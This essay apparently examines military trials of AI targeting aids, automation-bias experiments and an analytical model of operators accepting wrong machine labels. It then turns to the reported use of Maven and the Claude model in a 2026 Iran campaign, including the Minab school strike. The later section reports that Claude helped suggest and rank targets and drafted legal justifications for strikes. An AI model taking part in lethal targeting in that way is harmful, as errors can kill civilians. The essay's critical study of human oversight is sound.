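| MASH | 50 to 60 minutes per tasking | Not published | Five or six taskings in that time; accuracy not published |

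Results for people using the tools are easy to confuse with results for the software itself. Breaking Defense reported that the DASH 1 tools doubled the number of problems people could address, but Cannon had said that the software responded to more than twice as many problems as people did alone. These are different results, because software can answer a problem without an officer reading the answer.

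The U.S. Department of War gave DASH 2 results only for the software's speed, output and accuracy, but figures for the human operators probably exist. The final demonstrations compared people working alone with people using the tools, and the organizers measured speed, quantity and quality. The Air Force's 711th Human Performance Wing also collected data on operators' performance and workload.

An officer who reviews a tool's plans can raise or lower the share that are valid. Suppose the tool's plans are valid 97 percent of the time and the officer's own plans 48 percent of the time, as in DASH 3. If she replaces only the tool's invalid plans with her own, about 98 percent of the final plans will be valid. If she instead replaces one in five at random, 87 percent will be. The published scores would be the same in both cases, so we can't tell from them whether Air Force officers reject the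 right plans.

Frost told the Dayton Daily News that human-machine teams "will be able to outperform any person or machine working independently." Colonel O'Callaghan's Army test had gaps, but it gave scores for people alone, software alone, and the two together. The DASH trials have not yet produced a public comparison of the three.

The main figure for MASH comes from one participant, Captain Adam Sochia, an air battle manager quoted in Henley's *Space Force integrates with Air Force in AI sprint* (2026). He said that a week earlier his team had needed 50 minutes to an hour for one tasking, but with the tool they completed five or six in the same time, or roughly one every ten minutes. He called the tool's options accurate but gave no measure of accuracy, and his team may have worked faster than others. In DefenseScoop's *Air Force, Space Force combine multiple AI tools* (2026), Ohlund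 said that data analysis was still going on and that early trends resembled those of the previous trials.

Because MASH joined three tools in sequence, researchers could have used it to measure how often a mistake by the first tool ended up in the final plan, which the single-function trials could not show. The public accounts describe how well the software exchanged data, but not how errors passed from one tool to the next.

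### Practice, tuning and judges

In DASH 1, every crew worked first without the tools and then with them. By the second phase, the operators knew the setting and the kinds of problem better, so practice may explain part of any improvement. Suppose a crew took 14 minutes per decision without the software and two minutes with it, a seven-fold improvement. If practice alone would have cut that to nine minutes, the software accounts for a 4.5-fold improvement, which is still impressive. The same reasoning applies to Captain Sochia's team, which had gained a week of experience by the time he made his comparison.

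The software also improved as the trials went on. During DASH 2, developers tested their code in 45-minute simulations, often sitting beside the battle managers. Some ran through a simulation themselves while airmen explained the problem. At MASH, the developers sat directly behind the operators, and Frost said the volume and quality of the submitted courses of action rose remarkably in the second week.

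This is a sensible way to build software, because operators know things that developers would take months to discover. But it makes the final score a poor guide to how the tool will do elsewhere, because the developers have learned what this scenario and these operators require. A tool can do badly in conditions its engineers didn't prepare for, as General Simpson's target recognizer did when the sensor's angle changed. The published accounts don't establish whether the final runs used problems the developers had never seen.

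In the July 2026 DASH, the laboratory showed vendors and operators measurements from each run in real time. This feedback helps vendors find out quickly why an operator is waiting, and it gives them a reason to improve whichever measurements are displayed. Henley reports that Ryan Hilliard, who leads command-and-control research in one of the laboratory's directorates, called the measurements "process execution metrics." The term suggests that they track time and completed steps more than the quality of operators' choices.

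Neither Henley nor Breaking Defense identified who judged whether the DASH 3 plans were valid, or reported whether the judges knew which plans came from software. A judge who knows may grade software plans more harshly, or may be impressed by a complete, neatly formatted plan. It would also help to know how often two judges agreed. If they disagreed about one plan in ten, the judging would be too inconsistent to support a score as precise as 97 percent.

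At MASH, the airmen and Space Force members using the tools also served as "expert evaluators," whose job was to find the limits of the AI's logic. They had the right expertise, but they had also spent two weeks helping to shape the tools, and people tend to think well of a product that includes their suggestions.

Judging what counts as valid will get harder as the trials become more realistic. The July 2026 scenarios included changes to the rules of engagement during a run, and Ohlund said his team was moving toward ambiguous problems with no perfect answer. Such problems are closer to real targeting decisions, but they are also the ones experienced officers are most likely to judge differently.

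Besides measuring accuracy, the organizers wanted to learn what the software should do, write requirements for buying it and show that companies could build it quickly. Two weeks with industry volunteers is enough for those aims. Claude said a tool for real use would need a longer coding period, since a sprint leaves no time for "all the checks and balances."

Officials have cited the figures as evidence of performance, but all the figures are preliminary. Cannon's numbers came from an "initial analysis," and the Air Force described the DASH 2 and DASH 3 numbers as initial results. None of the published accounts gives the number of operators, the number of plans judged or a margin of error. No full report on any of the six trials appears to be public.

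### Wrong options and the cockpit

The evidence from the cockpit is more limited. In Lockheed Martin's Project Overwatch flight test, an AI model aboard an F-35 showed the pilot potential targets. The test demonstrated that a fighter can carry such a model and display its output in flight. To show that the model helped the pilot identify targets better, the testers would need to count correct labels, false labels and missed targets, and compare the pilot's decisions with and without the display. No such results are publicly known.

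Not every pilot will use such a tool, and even an accurate tool doesn't improve results if it goes unused. The War Zone describes earlier tests by DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, in which at least one pilot switched off an AI assistant before it could help because he was convinced it would endanger him. He may have been right, and a test that recorded only whether pilots used the assistant couldn't show whether he was.

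None of the published results, from the cockpit or from Las Vegas, shows how often operators rejected a wrong option. Experiment 3 probably came closest, since observers recorded where people and the AI disagreed. But its operators worked out their answers independently, so a disagreement doesn't mean that anyone saw the AI's mistake and rejected it. The evaluators at MASH looked for mistakes because they had orders to, so a count of what they found would not show what a busy officer notices when she expects the tool to be right.

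Major General Luke Cropsey, who ran the Air Force's battle management programs, said in Air & Space Forces Magazine that people can check AI while its uses stay narrow, because they still have "a fairly good intuition" of what the results should look like. The DASH 3 operators had less of that intuition because many of the problems were outside their training. Checking a plan is often easier than writing one, so they may have been better reviewers than planners. But half of their own plans failed, which is reason to doubt that they would catch the three in a hundred that the software got wrong.

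## Whether operators catch the machine's mistakes

To measure how often people catch a machine's mistakes, researchers have to introduce mistakes deliberately. Psychologists and political scientists have given people advice, some of it wrong, and counted how many followed the wrong advice. In these *machine-wrong cases*, a good result depends on the operator rejecting the advice.

How often people catch the machine's mistakes varies a great deal between experiments. In one, West Point cadets followed wrong advice about one time in twelve. In another, students made the right choice only 13 percent of the time when an arrow pointed to the wrong object. The tasks differed in ways that probably matter. The cadets gave their own answer before they saw the advice and needed only seconds to check the picture, while the students saw the arrow first and could have spent most of a minute checking it.

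Operators also need to accept the machine's output when it is correct. An officer who rejected everything would catch every mistake but discard all the correct output. Researchers call the tendency to reject correct output because it comes from a machine *algorithm aversion*.

### The West Point experiment

In a May 2025 online survey, 236 cadets at the US Military Academy at West Point decided whether aircraft were friendly or hostile. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) compared the cadets' answers with those of civilians of similar age and education.

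Each aircraft had three features to check against a guide: wing taper, wing tip shape and tail shape. The cadets began with five practice rounds, which had no time limit and gave immediate feedback. In the ten scored rounds, they had 10 or 7 seconds, and the picture hid some features. After answering, a cadet usually received a recommendation from a "team member," either an AI algorithm or a human analyst. The survey described this adviser either as extensively tested and trained or as still in testing. The cadet could keep her answer or change it. In about one round in nine, she received no advice and her first answer stood.

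The researchers chose at random whether the advice was right, and about half of it was wrong, including about half of the advice from the "extensively tested" algorithm. The cadets weren't told this.

The civilians were 702 people aged 25 or younger who had attended university. They came from a survey of 9,000 adults in nine countries, for which Horowitz and Kahn had designed the task (*Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, 2023). To measure automation bias, Kahn and colleagues looked only at AI advice given in the five easier rounds, where a careful person could work out the answer from the picture.

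| | Cadets | Civilians |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers in practice | 77% | 52% |
| Easier rounds with AI advice | 516 | 1,592 |
| Changed to a wrong answer on AI advice, as a share of those rounds | 3.9% (20 rounds) | 9.0% (143 rounds) |
| The same, counting only rounds where the AI was wrong (adjusted) | 8.3% | 18.2% |
| 95 percent confidence interval for the adjusted figure | 4.4–12.1% | 15.0–21.3% |

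The adjusted figures are more useful, because people can follow wrong advice only in rounds where the advice is wrong. They also account for differences in age, sex, practice score, knowledge of AI and attitudes toward it. By either measure, the cadets followed wrong advice less than half as often as the civilians. The gap is unlikely to be due to chance, although the cadets' figure is based on only 20 mistakes.

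### Why the cadets did better

Kahn and colleagues think military education and exposure to AI may explain the difference, though they say they can't prove it. The cadets knew more about AI. Fourteen percent answered both questions of a short AI quiz correctly, compared with only 25 of the 9,000 people in the original survey. The cadets were also more doubtful about AI's accuracy. Cadets who disagreed that AI is generally more accurate than humans outnumbered those who agreed by 7 percentage points, while among the civilians, those who agreed outnumbered those who disagreed by 27 points.

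But the researchers' regression gives this explanation little support. Once the analysis accounted for people's group, neither their AI background nor their attitude toward AI predicted whether they followed wrong advice. If lessons about AI had protected the cadets, the better-informed cadets should have followed wrong advice less often than the others. The sample may have been too small to show this difference.

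The cadets may have been better than the civilians at recognizing aircraft, or have tried harder. The civilians got 52 percent right in practice, with no time limit, when guessing would have given 50, and people who are guessing have little reason to stick to their first answer. The regression controlled for practice scores, but five practice rounds give only a rough measure of skill. The groups also differed in other ways. The cadets were 72 percent male and took the survey three years later, when more people had used AI tools, and most of the civilians presumably weren't American.

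An air force would want to know which explanation is right so it can decide whether to spend training hours teaching operators how AI works or how to tell a launcher from a fuel truck.

### The puzzle of the rejected advice

The paper also reports that cadets rejected correct AI advice in 44.4 percent of rounds and civilians in 45.1 percent. Kahn and colleagues conclude that both groups were far more likely to reject good advice than to accept bad advice.

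Those figures are too high to count only rejections of correct advice. A cadet can reject correct advice only if her own first answer was wrong. The AI was right in about half the rounds, and cadets were wrong 23 percent of the time in practice, so they should have had the chance to reject correct advice in about 12 rounds in 100. The 44 percent apparently includes cadets who already agreed with the AI and had nothing to change. The researchers acknowledge part of the problem, saying their measure can't fully separate distrust of the system from confidence in one's first answer.

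The published counts allow a rough correction. If the AI was right in 258 of the cadets' 516 rounds, and the cadets kept their first answer in 229 of those, they changed to the right answer in about 29. At their practice error rate, they would have started with a wrong answer in about 59 of those 258 rounds, so they corrected about half of their mistakes when the AI was right. When the AI was wrong, they switched to a wrong answer in 20 of the roughly 199 rounds where they had started with the right one, or one in ten. The same arithmetic suggests that the civilians corrected about a fifth of their mistakes when the AI was right and gave up about a third of their right answers when it was wrong.

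By these estimates, the cadets were good at judging which advice to take, a more encouraging result than the paper's own conclusion. But the estimates depend on guesses about the cadets' first answers, and the paper gives inconsistent figures for how often cadets changed their answers overall (14 percent in a table, 6.5 percent in the text).

### What the cadets' task left out

The cadets gave an answer before they saw any advice, but an officer looking at a screen of labeled objects usually sees the machine's answer first. The experiment therefore measured how readily people give up a judgment they have already made. Critics worry at least as much that people who see the label first may not form a judgment of their own at all, which the experiment didn't test.

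The design also couldn't test whether people notice targets that the machine misses. The cadets received a recommendation every time they had a chance to correct an answer, so nothing in the task corresponded to a launcher that the software had failed to mark. Their results therefore don't show how well people would do at the spot checks that Lowrance and colleagues rely on to find missed targets.

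The cadets were also under little pressure. The median cadet finished in 12 minutes, with no commander waiting and no lives at risk. Of the 529 cadets invited, 45 percent completed the survey, for a bonus worth 0.1 percent of the course's points. An officer who had used the algorithm for months and found it reliable might stop checking it, but none of the cadets had that experience.

Kahn and colleagues report that cadets changed their answers 8.5 percent of the time when the adviser was described as extensively tested and 4.6 percent when it was described as still in testing. Whether the adviser was a person or an algorithm made almost no difference. Both the extensively tested adviser and the one still in testing were wrong equally often in this experiment, though Kahn and colleagues interpret the cadets' responses as a sign of well-calibrated trust, and a test record is normally a good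 reason to trust a tool. An officer who hears that a planning tool scored 97 percent in Las Vegas may likewise defer to it more readily, even if her problem is unlike those in the trial.

### A little knowledge of AI

Horowitz and Kahn's earlier survey covered the United States, Russia, China, France, Australia, Japan, South Korea, Sweden and the United Kingdom. Respondents changed their answer 23 percent of the time after receiving advice from a person or an algorithm.

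The researchers scored each person's background in AI by combining knowledge, familiarity and experience. They expected people who knew nothing about AI to distrust it, people who knew a little to rely on it too much, and people who knew a lot to fall somewhere between. This prediction follows the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which beginners overrate their own understanding. The results roughly matched it. People with the least background had an estimated 20 percent chance of changing an answer on AI advice, compared with 25 percent for those in the middle and 16 percent for those with the most.

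These differences are modest, and changing an answer isn't necessarily a mistake, since about half the advice was right. An analysis in the appendix comes closer to measuring judgment by counting only changes from wrong to right or from right to wrong. Among people who had done poorly in practice, about 50 percent of these changes were improvements for those with little AI background, and nearly 70 percent for those with a lot. So knowing about AI may help people choose which advice to take, although the smaller cadet study found no such effect.

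Confidence also mattered. People who got every practice round wrong changed their answers in response to AI advice more than 25 percent of the time, compared with 18 percent for people who got every round right.

Horowitz and Kahn justified surveying the public partly by saying there was no reason to expect military personnel to do this task differently, but their later work with cadets provides a reason. Much of the research on automation bias uses students or the general public, and it may overstate how often trained people make errors by following a machine. That would fit Jamieson and Skraaning's nuclear-plant simulator study, in which professional operators didn't show the trade-off found in laboratory volunteers.

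### Cues that point to the wrong object

A wrong cue can do more damage than the cadets' results suggest, because it directs a person's search before she has formed an opinion. *Fast, Accurate, But Sometimes Too-Compelling Support* (Warden, Wickens and colleagues, 2023) tested this with 56 psychology students wearing augmented-reality headsets. The students spent five seconds studying a picture of an object made of toy blocks, then looked for the object among 48 similar ones around a room.

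Sometimes the students searched unaided, and sometimes the headset showed an arrow pointing to the target, a small map marking its position, or an icon showing what it looked like. The cue was always right for half the students and wrong in 17 percent of trials for the other half. In those trials, the target was missing from the room and the cue indicated an object that closely resembled it, so the correct response was to report the target absent. The researchers had warned the second group that the cues might be wrong.

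| | Cue right | Cue wrong | Average with cue wrong in 17% of trials |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arrow | 89% correct | 13% correct | About 76% |
| Icon | 80% correct | 43% correct | About 74% |
| No cue | | | About 65% |

The arrow was a better aid than the icon on average, but a much worse one when the cue was wrong. With the icon, students had to search for the target themselves, but they could compare each candidate with the picture. This protected them from some of the errors but made them slower than students with no cue. An air force that chose the icon for its safety would have to give up the speed it wanted from a cueing tool.

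The 13 percent needs careful interpretation, because to be right on those trials a student had to conclude that the target was not among the 48 objects, which is harder than finding one that is there. But the response times suggest that most students didn't try very hard. They took about 11 seconds when they followed the wrong arrow and about 41 seconds when they correctly overruled it.

A correct cue can also make operators miss other targets. In *Effects of Frame of Reference and Viewing Condition on Attentional Issues*, Yeh, Wickens and Seagull (1998) had eight soldiers and eight civilians search virtual hills for tanks, soldiers and land mines. An arrow pointed to half of these targets. Occasionally the terrain also contained a nuclear device, which no arrow marked, and the researchers told participants that reporting it was their top priority. The arrows helped people find the expected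 targets but drew their attention away from the device.

When a detector correctly draws a box around a launcher, the box could keep an analyst from noticing the people walking toward it. No accuracy score for the detector would reveal the analyst's oversight, because the detection was correct.

The effect seems weaker when cues are less reliable. In a later experiment with 16 military personnel, *Effects of Cue Reliability, Realism, and Interactivity on Biases of Attention* (Yeh and Wickens, 2000) compared cues that were always right with cues that were right 75 percent of the time. Participants noticed an unexpected target next to a cued one more often when the cues were less reliable, presumably because they had kept looking around. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review that similarly found that people make more automation-bias errors with a tool that is always highly accurate than with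 one whose accuracy varies. Improving a detector therefore reduces its mistakes but may make operators less likely to catch those that remain.

### Recommendations that are wrong

The experiment closest to the Air Force's match-effectors function is nearly twenty years old. In *Effects of Imperfect Automation on Decision Making in a Simulated Command and Control Task* (Rovira, McGarry and Parasuraman, 2007), 18 people paired enemy targets with friendly units that could strike them. Sometimes the software only organized relevant information, such as distances. At other times it recommended pairings, ranging from a ranked list of every possibility to a single best choice. The software's overall reliability also varied.

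When the software was right, people decided faster than they did without it. When the more reliable version was wrong, its recommendations hurt people's accuracy more than its information did. When the less reliable version was wrong, both kinds of help hurt accuracy. The researchers advised designers who can't guarantee correct recommendations to provide information support instead, or to give users a way to inspect the raw data.

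This fits the combined analysis by Onnasch and colleagues, in which failures did more harm when automation moved from analyzing information to selecting an action. A likely reason is that a person given organized distances still has to compare them and may notice an odd number, while a person given a single recommended pairing never has to look at the numbers. A simplified simulation with eighteen people can't show how large the effect would be among battle managers, but the task was structured like theirs, and nobody has published a comparable test of the current tools.

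### Two Patriot shootdowns and an airliner

During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, American Patriot air-defense missiles shot down a British Tornado and, in a separate incident, a US Navy F/A-18, killing three airmen in total. Horowitz and Kahn attribute the losses partly to failures in the Patriot's automated tracking and in its identification friend-or-foe equipment, which is supposed to distinguish friendly aircraft from enemy aircraft and missiles. They describe how an error in an automated aid led to further human and machine failures. Units' established practice of defaulting to the automated settings made the problem worse.

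The Patriot crews were in a worse position than the cadets, who could look at the wings and tail. An air-defense operator sees a track on a radar screen and relies on other equipment to confirm what it is. If the tracking software and the identification equipment fail together, an operator who doubts the track may find nothing to support her doubt, and telling her to be more skeptical wouldn't give her the missing information.

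Kahn and colleagues point out that standing procedures can also make personnel trust an algorithm more than its accuracy warrants. Operators might then make the same mistakes as people with automation bias simply by following those procedures, and testing individual officers for bias wouldn't reveal the cause.

Operators can also reject a machine's correct output, and that mistake can be even deadlier. In 1988 the cruiser USS *Vincennes* shot down Iran Air Flight 655, killing all 290 people aboard. According to Kahn and colleagues, the ship's Aegis combat system had correctly identified a civilian airliner, but the crew, under extreme stress, trusted their own mistaken judgment instead. A rule that favored human judgment over the computer would not have prevented the shootdown.

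### What a 90 percent tool does to accuracy

A simple model shows how these habits combine. Suppose a tool labels objects as launchers or harmless vehicles and is right 90 percent of the time. The officer using it accepts 95 percent of its correct labels and 60 percent of its wrong ones. When she doesn't accept a label, she decides as she would have without the tool.

Working alone, she would be right in 80 percent of the cases the tool gets right and 50 percent of those it gets wrong. She would do worse on the second group because a bad angle or a camouflage net tends to make a case hard for both people and machines. In 1,000 cases, the tool changes her results as follows.

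| | Cases | Correct without the tool | Correct with the tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tool right | 900 | 720 (80%) | 891 (99%) |
| Tool wrong | 100 | 50 (50%) | 20 (20%) |
| All cases | 1,000 | 770 (77%) | 911 (91%) |

When the machine is right, the operator accepts 95 percent of its labels and correctly labels 80 percent of the other 5 percent on her own, so she is right in 99 percent of these cases. When the machine is wrong, every label she accepts is an error. She rejects 40 percent of the labels and corrects half of those, so she is right in 20 percent of these cases.

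With the tool, her overall accuracy rises by 14 percentage points, but her accuracy when the tool is wrong falls by 30 points. Supporters and critics can both quote these results truthfully. She avoids 171 errors she would have made without the tool and makes 30 new ones.

To find where the tool stops helping, let *r* be the share of cases it gets right and keep her habits the same. Her accuracy with the tool is 0.99*r* + 0.20(1 − *r*), and without it 0.80*r* + 0.50(1 − *r*). The two are equal when

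0.19*r* = 0.30(1 − *r*), so *r* = 0.30 ÷ 0.49 ≈ 0.61.

If the tool's accuracy is below about 61 percent, using it makes the operator less accurate. At the roughly 25 percent that General Simpson reported for his target recognizer, she would be right 40 percent of the time with the tool and 58 percent without it.

The 60 percent acceptance rate for wrong cues is an assumption, and the experiments suggest a wide range. The cadets' results are compatible with a rate near 10 percent. If the students with the arrow would otherwise have been right 65 percent of the time, they must have accepted about 80 percent of the wrong cues. The next table varies only the acceptance rate.

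| Wrong labels she accepts | Accuracy when the tool is wrong | Overall accuracy with a 90% tool | Tool does harm below |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 45% | 94% | 21% |
| 30% | 35% | 93% | 44% |
| 60% | 20% | 91% | 61% |
| 80% | 10% | 90% | 68% |

From the first row to the last, the officer goes from catching most of the tool's errors to catching few, yet her overall accuracy drops by less than four points. A commander who watched only the overall score could easily miss this decline until the enemy changed its camouflage and the tool got worse.

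### Where the model could mislead

In the model, the officer's habits stay fixed as the tool's accuracy changes. Real operators adjust somewhat, as the people with the 75 percent cues did, so a tool that visibly deteriorates might do less harm than the break-even point implies. But operators have to notice the decline before they can adjust to it, and an officer who never learns how her decisions turned out, or learns only days later, may keep accepting labels at the old rate.

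It also assumes that the tool makes its errors in cases that people find hard. That would be wrong if the detector failed because of something that doesn't trouble a person, such as a change from desert to snow. If she would have been right 80 percent of the time in those cases too, following the tool makes more of her correct answers wrong, and the break-even point rises to about 72 percent.

The estimate also assumes that a label has no influence on an operator who rejects it. Someone who has just read "launcher" may see a launcher in a blurred image even after deciding to make up her own mind. Her accuracy on cases the machine gets wrong would then be below 20 percent.

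Finally, the model counts all errors equally. With the 90 percent tool, the officer gains 171 correct decisions and loses 30, so the tool does more good than harm unless each lost decision does at least 5.7 times as much harm as each gained decision prevents. A lost decision probably doesn't do that much harm in a search for launchers in an empty desert, but it might if the tool typically errs by labeling a farm vehicle a launcher and typically helps by saving an analyst from overlooking one launcher among many. The ratio of these harms would differ at each step of the kill chain, so the same officer using a tool with the same accuracy could find it worth having at the find step and dangerous at the target step.

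### When the pair does worse than the machine

All of these comparisons are between an officer with a tool and an officer alone. Frank Kendall's argument raises the harder comparison, between an officer with a tool and the tool alone. *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments that measured how well people, AI and the two together performed. On average, people with AI did better than people alone, but worse than either people alone or AI alone, whichever was better. The losses were in tasks that involved making decisions, while there were gains in tasks that involved creating content.

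People and AI together tended to do better than either alone when people were better than the AI at the task, but worse than the AI alone when the AI was better. A plausible explanation is that people who know a task better than the AI can also tell when to overrule it.

Colonel O'Callaghan's test fits the favorable pattern, since people beat the AI and the two together did best. But in DASH 3, the best software far outperformed the people. If the general finding held there, officers reviewing that software's plans would have lowered the share that were valid. The meta-analysis covers many kinds of task and few trained military staff, so it gives a reason to test the effect of officers' review but can't replace that test.

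In the model, the tool alone is right in 900 cases out of 1,000, and the officer with the tool is right in 911, a narrow margin. She corrects 20 of the tool's errors but replaces 9 of its right labels with wrong ones. If she rejected 15 percent of the right labels instead of 5, without getting any better at spotting the wrong ones, she would replace 27 right labels with wrong ones, and the pair would do worse than the tool alone.

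Accuracy alone would then favor removing her. But the 20 mistakes she corrects and the 27 she introduces may not be equally serious. If most of the 20 are families and fuel trucks that the software mistook for launchers, and most of the 27 are launchers that another aircraft can still catch an hour later, an air force has good reason to keep her.

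## Whether the time saved is spent on deliberation

An officer can correct the software only if she has time to examine its work. Her commanders' demands determine whether she can use the minutes it saves to do so.

At the MASH trial in May 2026, Captain Sochia's team used all the time it saved to complete more taskings. He estimated that the team completed five or six with the tool in the 50 minutes to an hour that one had taken before, or about 8 to 12 minutes each. The team could instead have finished one tasking in ten minutes and spent the other 45 discussing it.

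One would expect this in a trial meant to speed up operations. Colonel Ohlund told Henley that AI would help operators "deliver lethal effects faster than ever before." Using the time for more taskings can also be the right choice. If six launchers are about to fire and only one team is on duty, five more taskings may save more lives than 45 minutes of thought about the first.

Sochia's figures also don't show that his team thought less about each tasking, because nobody has published how the time was split between looking things up and judgment. Suppose that 50 of the original 55 minutes went on lookup and five on judgment. If the tool cut lookup to two minutes, a ten-minute tasking would leave eight minutes for judgment, up from five. If operating the tool took eight minutes, only two would be left for judgment.

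The split matters less than the number of taskings that arrive. An officer who spends *t* minutes assembling each tasking and receives *n* an hour has 60/*n* − *t* minutes to judge each one. Suppose that without the tool she handles one an hour, spending 50 minutes on assembly and 10 on judgment, and that the tool cuts assembly to two minutes.

| Taskings per hour, with the tool | Minutes to judge each |
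|---|---|
| 1 | 58 |
| 3 | 18 |
| 5 | 10 |
| 6 | 8 |
| 12 | 3 |

The officer has more time for each judgment than before until the load reaches five an hour, roughly the rate at which Sochia's team worked. Beyond that, better software hardly helps. At twelve an hour, cutting assembly from two minutes to one adds one minute to each judgment, while sharing the load with a second officer adds five.

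### Reading 300 options

The software also creates work, because someone has to read its output. In DASH 2, two vendors' tools each produced about 300 options for each of some 20 problems. Nobody has published a measured time for reading an option and seeing whether it makes sense, but if an officer needed 30 seconds, reading all 300 would take two and a half hours for one problem and 50 hours for all 20. At 10 seconds each, one problem would still take 50 minutes, and the launcher may be in the open for only 20 minutes.

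So she reads from the top of the list, and the ranking determines which options she considers. Even if she spent all ten minutes of a tasking on reading, she would get through only 20 of the 300 options.

Suppose that ten of the 300 options would keep the family in the farmhouse out of danger, and that the ranking does not factor this in. She has about a 16 percent chance of seeing at least one of these if she reads the first five options, and about a 50 percent chance if she reads the first 20. Her chances are worse if faster plans are ranked higher and the safer plans are slower.

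No officer has ever read everything, so it would be unfair to hold an officer who chooses from five ranked options to that standard. General Claude said that people working alone in DASH 2 came up with three options in 16 minutes, so five options give her more to choose from. But an officer who writes her own options knows what she was trying to achieve with each, while one who reads a ranked list has to find out how the options were ranked before she can guess what is further down.

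### A thousand targets in 24 hours

The 2026 US campaign against Iran provides wartime evidence, though much of it comes from anonymous officials. *Inside the U.S. 'kill chain' that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026), a Bloomberg investigation published in the Los Angeles Times, describes the Maven Smart System as the center of the targeting process. Maven combined more than 150 data inputs and came between the first intelligence reports and the later reviews.

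Maven also included Claude, a large language model made by Anthropic. According to the Washington Examiner's *Iran war is a harbinger of future AI-powered warfare*, sources told the Washington Post that Maven and Claude together "suggested hundreds of targets," supplied coordinates and ranked the targets by importance. Military Times' *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon's AI targeting push* (2026) adds that Claude drafted legal justifications for the strikes. Admiral Brad Cooper, who ran the campaign, has confirmed that his staff used several advanced AI tools, but his command's published fact sheets do not list Maven. It is fairly clear that AI helped propose and rank targets, but the number it was first to propose is not public.

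US forces reportedly struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. *Defence AI Beyond the Headlines*, from the British defense think tank RUSI, finds no precedent for this rate of precision strikes in modern US history. A thousand targets in a day averages one every 86 seconds, but that doesn't establish how long officers had to decide on each. Craig Jones, who studies military lawyers, seemed to suggest that the time was that short when he called the machine's recommendations "quicker in some ways than the speed of thought," as Fortune (2026) reported.

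But 86 seconds is the average interval between strikes. The decisions came earlier, and many people worked on them at once. Newswav's *Old intelligence and AI?*, which draws on the Washington Post, reports that officials had been developing targets in Iran for several years and added hundreds of locations in the weeks before the war. The campaign reached about 13,000 targets in 38 days, so the average after the first day was about 320 a day, less than a third of the opening rate. A stock of prepared targets would explain some of the drop.

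The final review is a better guide to the time spent. According to Berliner Zeitung's *Palantir-KI Maven*, a German summary of the Bloomberg investigation, staff reassessed and approved more than 1,000 targets within a few days, a task that once took weeks or months. If the review took three 12-hour days, 20 teams dividing the targets would have had an average of about 43 minutes for each, and five teams about 11 minutes. Nobody has published the number of teams, and an average would not show whether any targets got almost no attention.

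### The strike on the Minab school

On the first day, February 28, two Tomahawk cruise missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school and its grounds in Minab, southern Iran. Airwars (2026), which records civilian casualties, counts at least 157 people killed, most of them children, and at least 95 wounded. Other death counts range from just over 150 to more than 170.

The school stood less than 100 yards from a naval base of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps and had once been inside its perimeter. Commercial satellite images show that walls and separate entrances divided the two by 2017. An image from 2018 shows painted walls, a soccer pitch and play markings. One US analyst noticed changes in 2019 and recorded them in a system not connected to the main targeting database, which still listed the site as a Guard facility. Staff put the outdated entry into Maven with the other records,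 and the site was among the targets recommended for the first day.

Officials involved in the Pentagon's internal investigation described this sequence to Bloomberg. They blamed outdated intelligence, cuts to civilian-protection teams, too much reliance on AI and an order for an overwhelming assault that left little time to finish the target list. NDTV's *An AI 'Kill Chain' Was Behind US Strikes On Iranian School* cites a New York Times report that targeting staff used a seven-year-old satellite image that did not show the school. That account is hard to reconcile with the images from 2017 and 2018, unless the staff's image was older than reported or nobody recognized what was in it.

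The Pentagon began its investigation in March. In mid-October, Common Dreams' *Pentagon Plans to Withhold Report on US Massacre of Iranian Kids* (2026) reported a plan to withhold the findings until after the November 3 midterm elections. They were still unpublished on November 26, according to O'Connor's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (2026). The US military has publicly acknowledged only that the attack "correlated" with its strikes on the base.

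A United Nations fact-finding mission concluded in September that the United States had failed to do everything feasible to verify the target and that this "went beyond negligence." Hindustan Times' *AI use, faulty intel, dated imagery* reports that the mission found reasonable grounds to believe the strike was a war crime, though the mission's report is not binding.

AI's part is much less certain. The New Indian Express' *How an AI-assisted 'Kill Chain' led to the Minab school strike* points out that no available reporting shows an AI system deciding on its own to attack the school. The false classification was a record people had made several years earlier. Former military officials told Semafor that people, not AI, were to blame, because people had given Maven outdated data.

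But the officials who spoke to Bloomberg also said that some staff at US Central Command, which ran the campaign, mistakenly expected Maven to flag stale or inconsistent intelligence. It is unclear why. Palantir, which makes Maven, told Bloomberg that it is not responsible for the underlying data or for identifying deficiencies in the intelligence, and that there is no evidence its software was at fault. If both accounts are right, staff took the absence of a warning as a sign that the record was sound, although nobody had set up the software to check it. This resembles automation bias, but an officer who misunderstands what a tool does could make the same mistake even if the tool were perfectly accurate.

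People still reviewed the site at several stages. Analysts, imagery specialists, lawyers and commanders all took part, and none of them stopped the strike. Adding reviewers helps little if they all start from the same false record.

In past conflicts, staff spent hours preparing lists of proposed targets, and Maven cut much of that work to several minutes. According to the officials, the people checking sites before the strike got little of the saved time, because most of it went to meeting the order for a mass assault.

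Maven itself may not have reduced the time reviewers had for each target. If the White House had demanded 1,000 targets from a staff working with spreadsheets, each target would have received even less attention. Critics could reply that nobody would have demanded that many from such a staff. That is plausible, since General Franks had to wait three or four days for a few dozen targets in 2003, but no public account shows what planners would have ordered without Maven.

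More time might not have been enough either. The analyst's note went unused for about seven years, though there was no rush for most of that period. Extra time could have helped only if someone used it to re-examine the site and someone was able to correct the record.

Central Command has since changed its procedures. The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL*, a secondhand report of Bloomberg's coverage, describes dozens of changes to Maven and stricter rules for refreshing planned targets before a strike. The software now re-examines the underlying intelligence and flags inconsistencies. A person familiar with the work told Bloomberg that it has already caught some anomalies. The software still can't correct the military's main databases by itself.

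### What the military gained

Cooper said in March that AI tools let leaders "cut through the noise and make smarter decisions faster than the enemy can react." The Washington Post's sources said that the increased speed reduced Iran's ability to strike back. If so, the faster pace may have saved American lives and lives in neighboring countries, and an assessment of the campaign has to count them. Cooper also said that US forces achieved their military objectives in under 40 days.

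Steven Feldstein of the Carnegie Endowment doubts that the pace brought the war closer to an end. He told O'Connor that leaders had "conflated speed/scale with military victory." By July, according to Axios, Cooper was telling the Pentagon and the White House that his forces had mostly exhausted the list of targets. In late November, Iran was still attacking US forces in the region. Software that finds targets quickly doesn't show whether destroying them will achieve anything. Planners could have spent some of the saved time on that question, though commanders misjudged wars long before they had AI.

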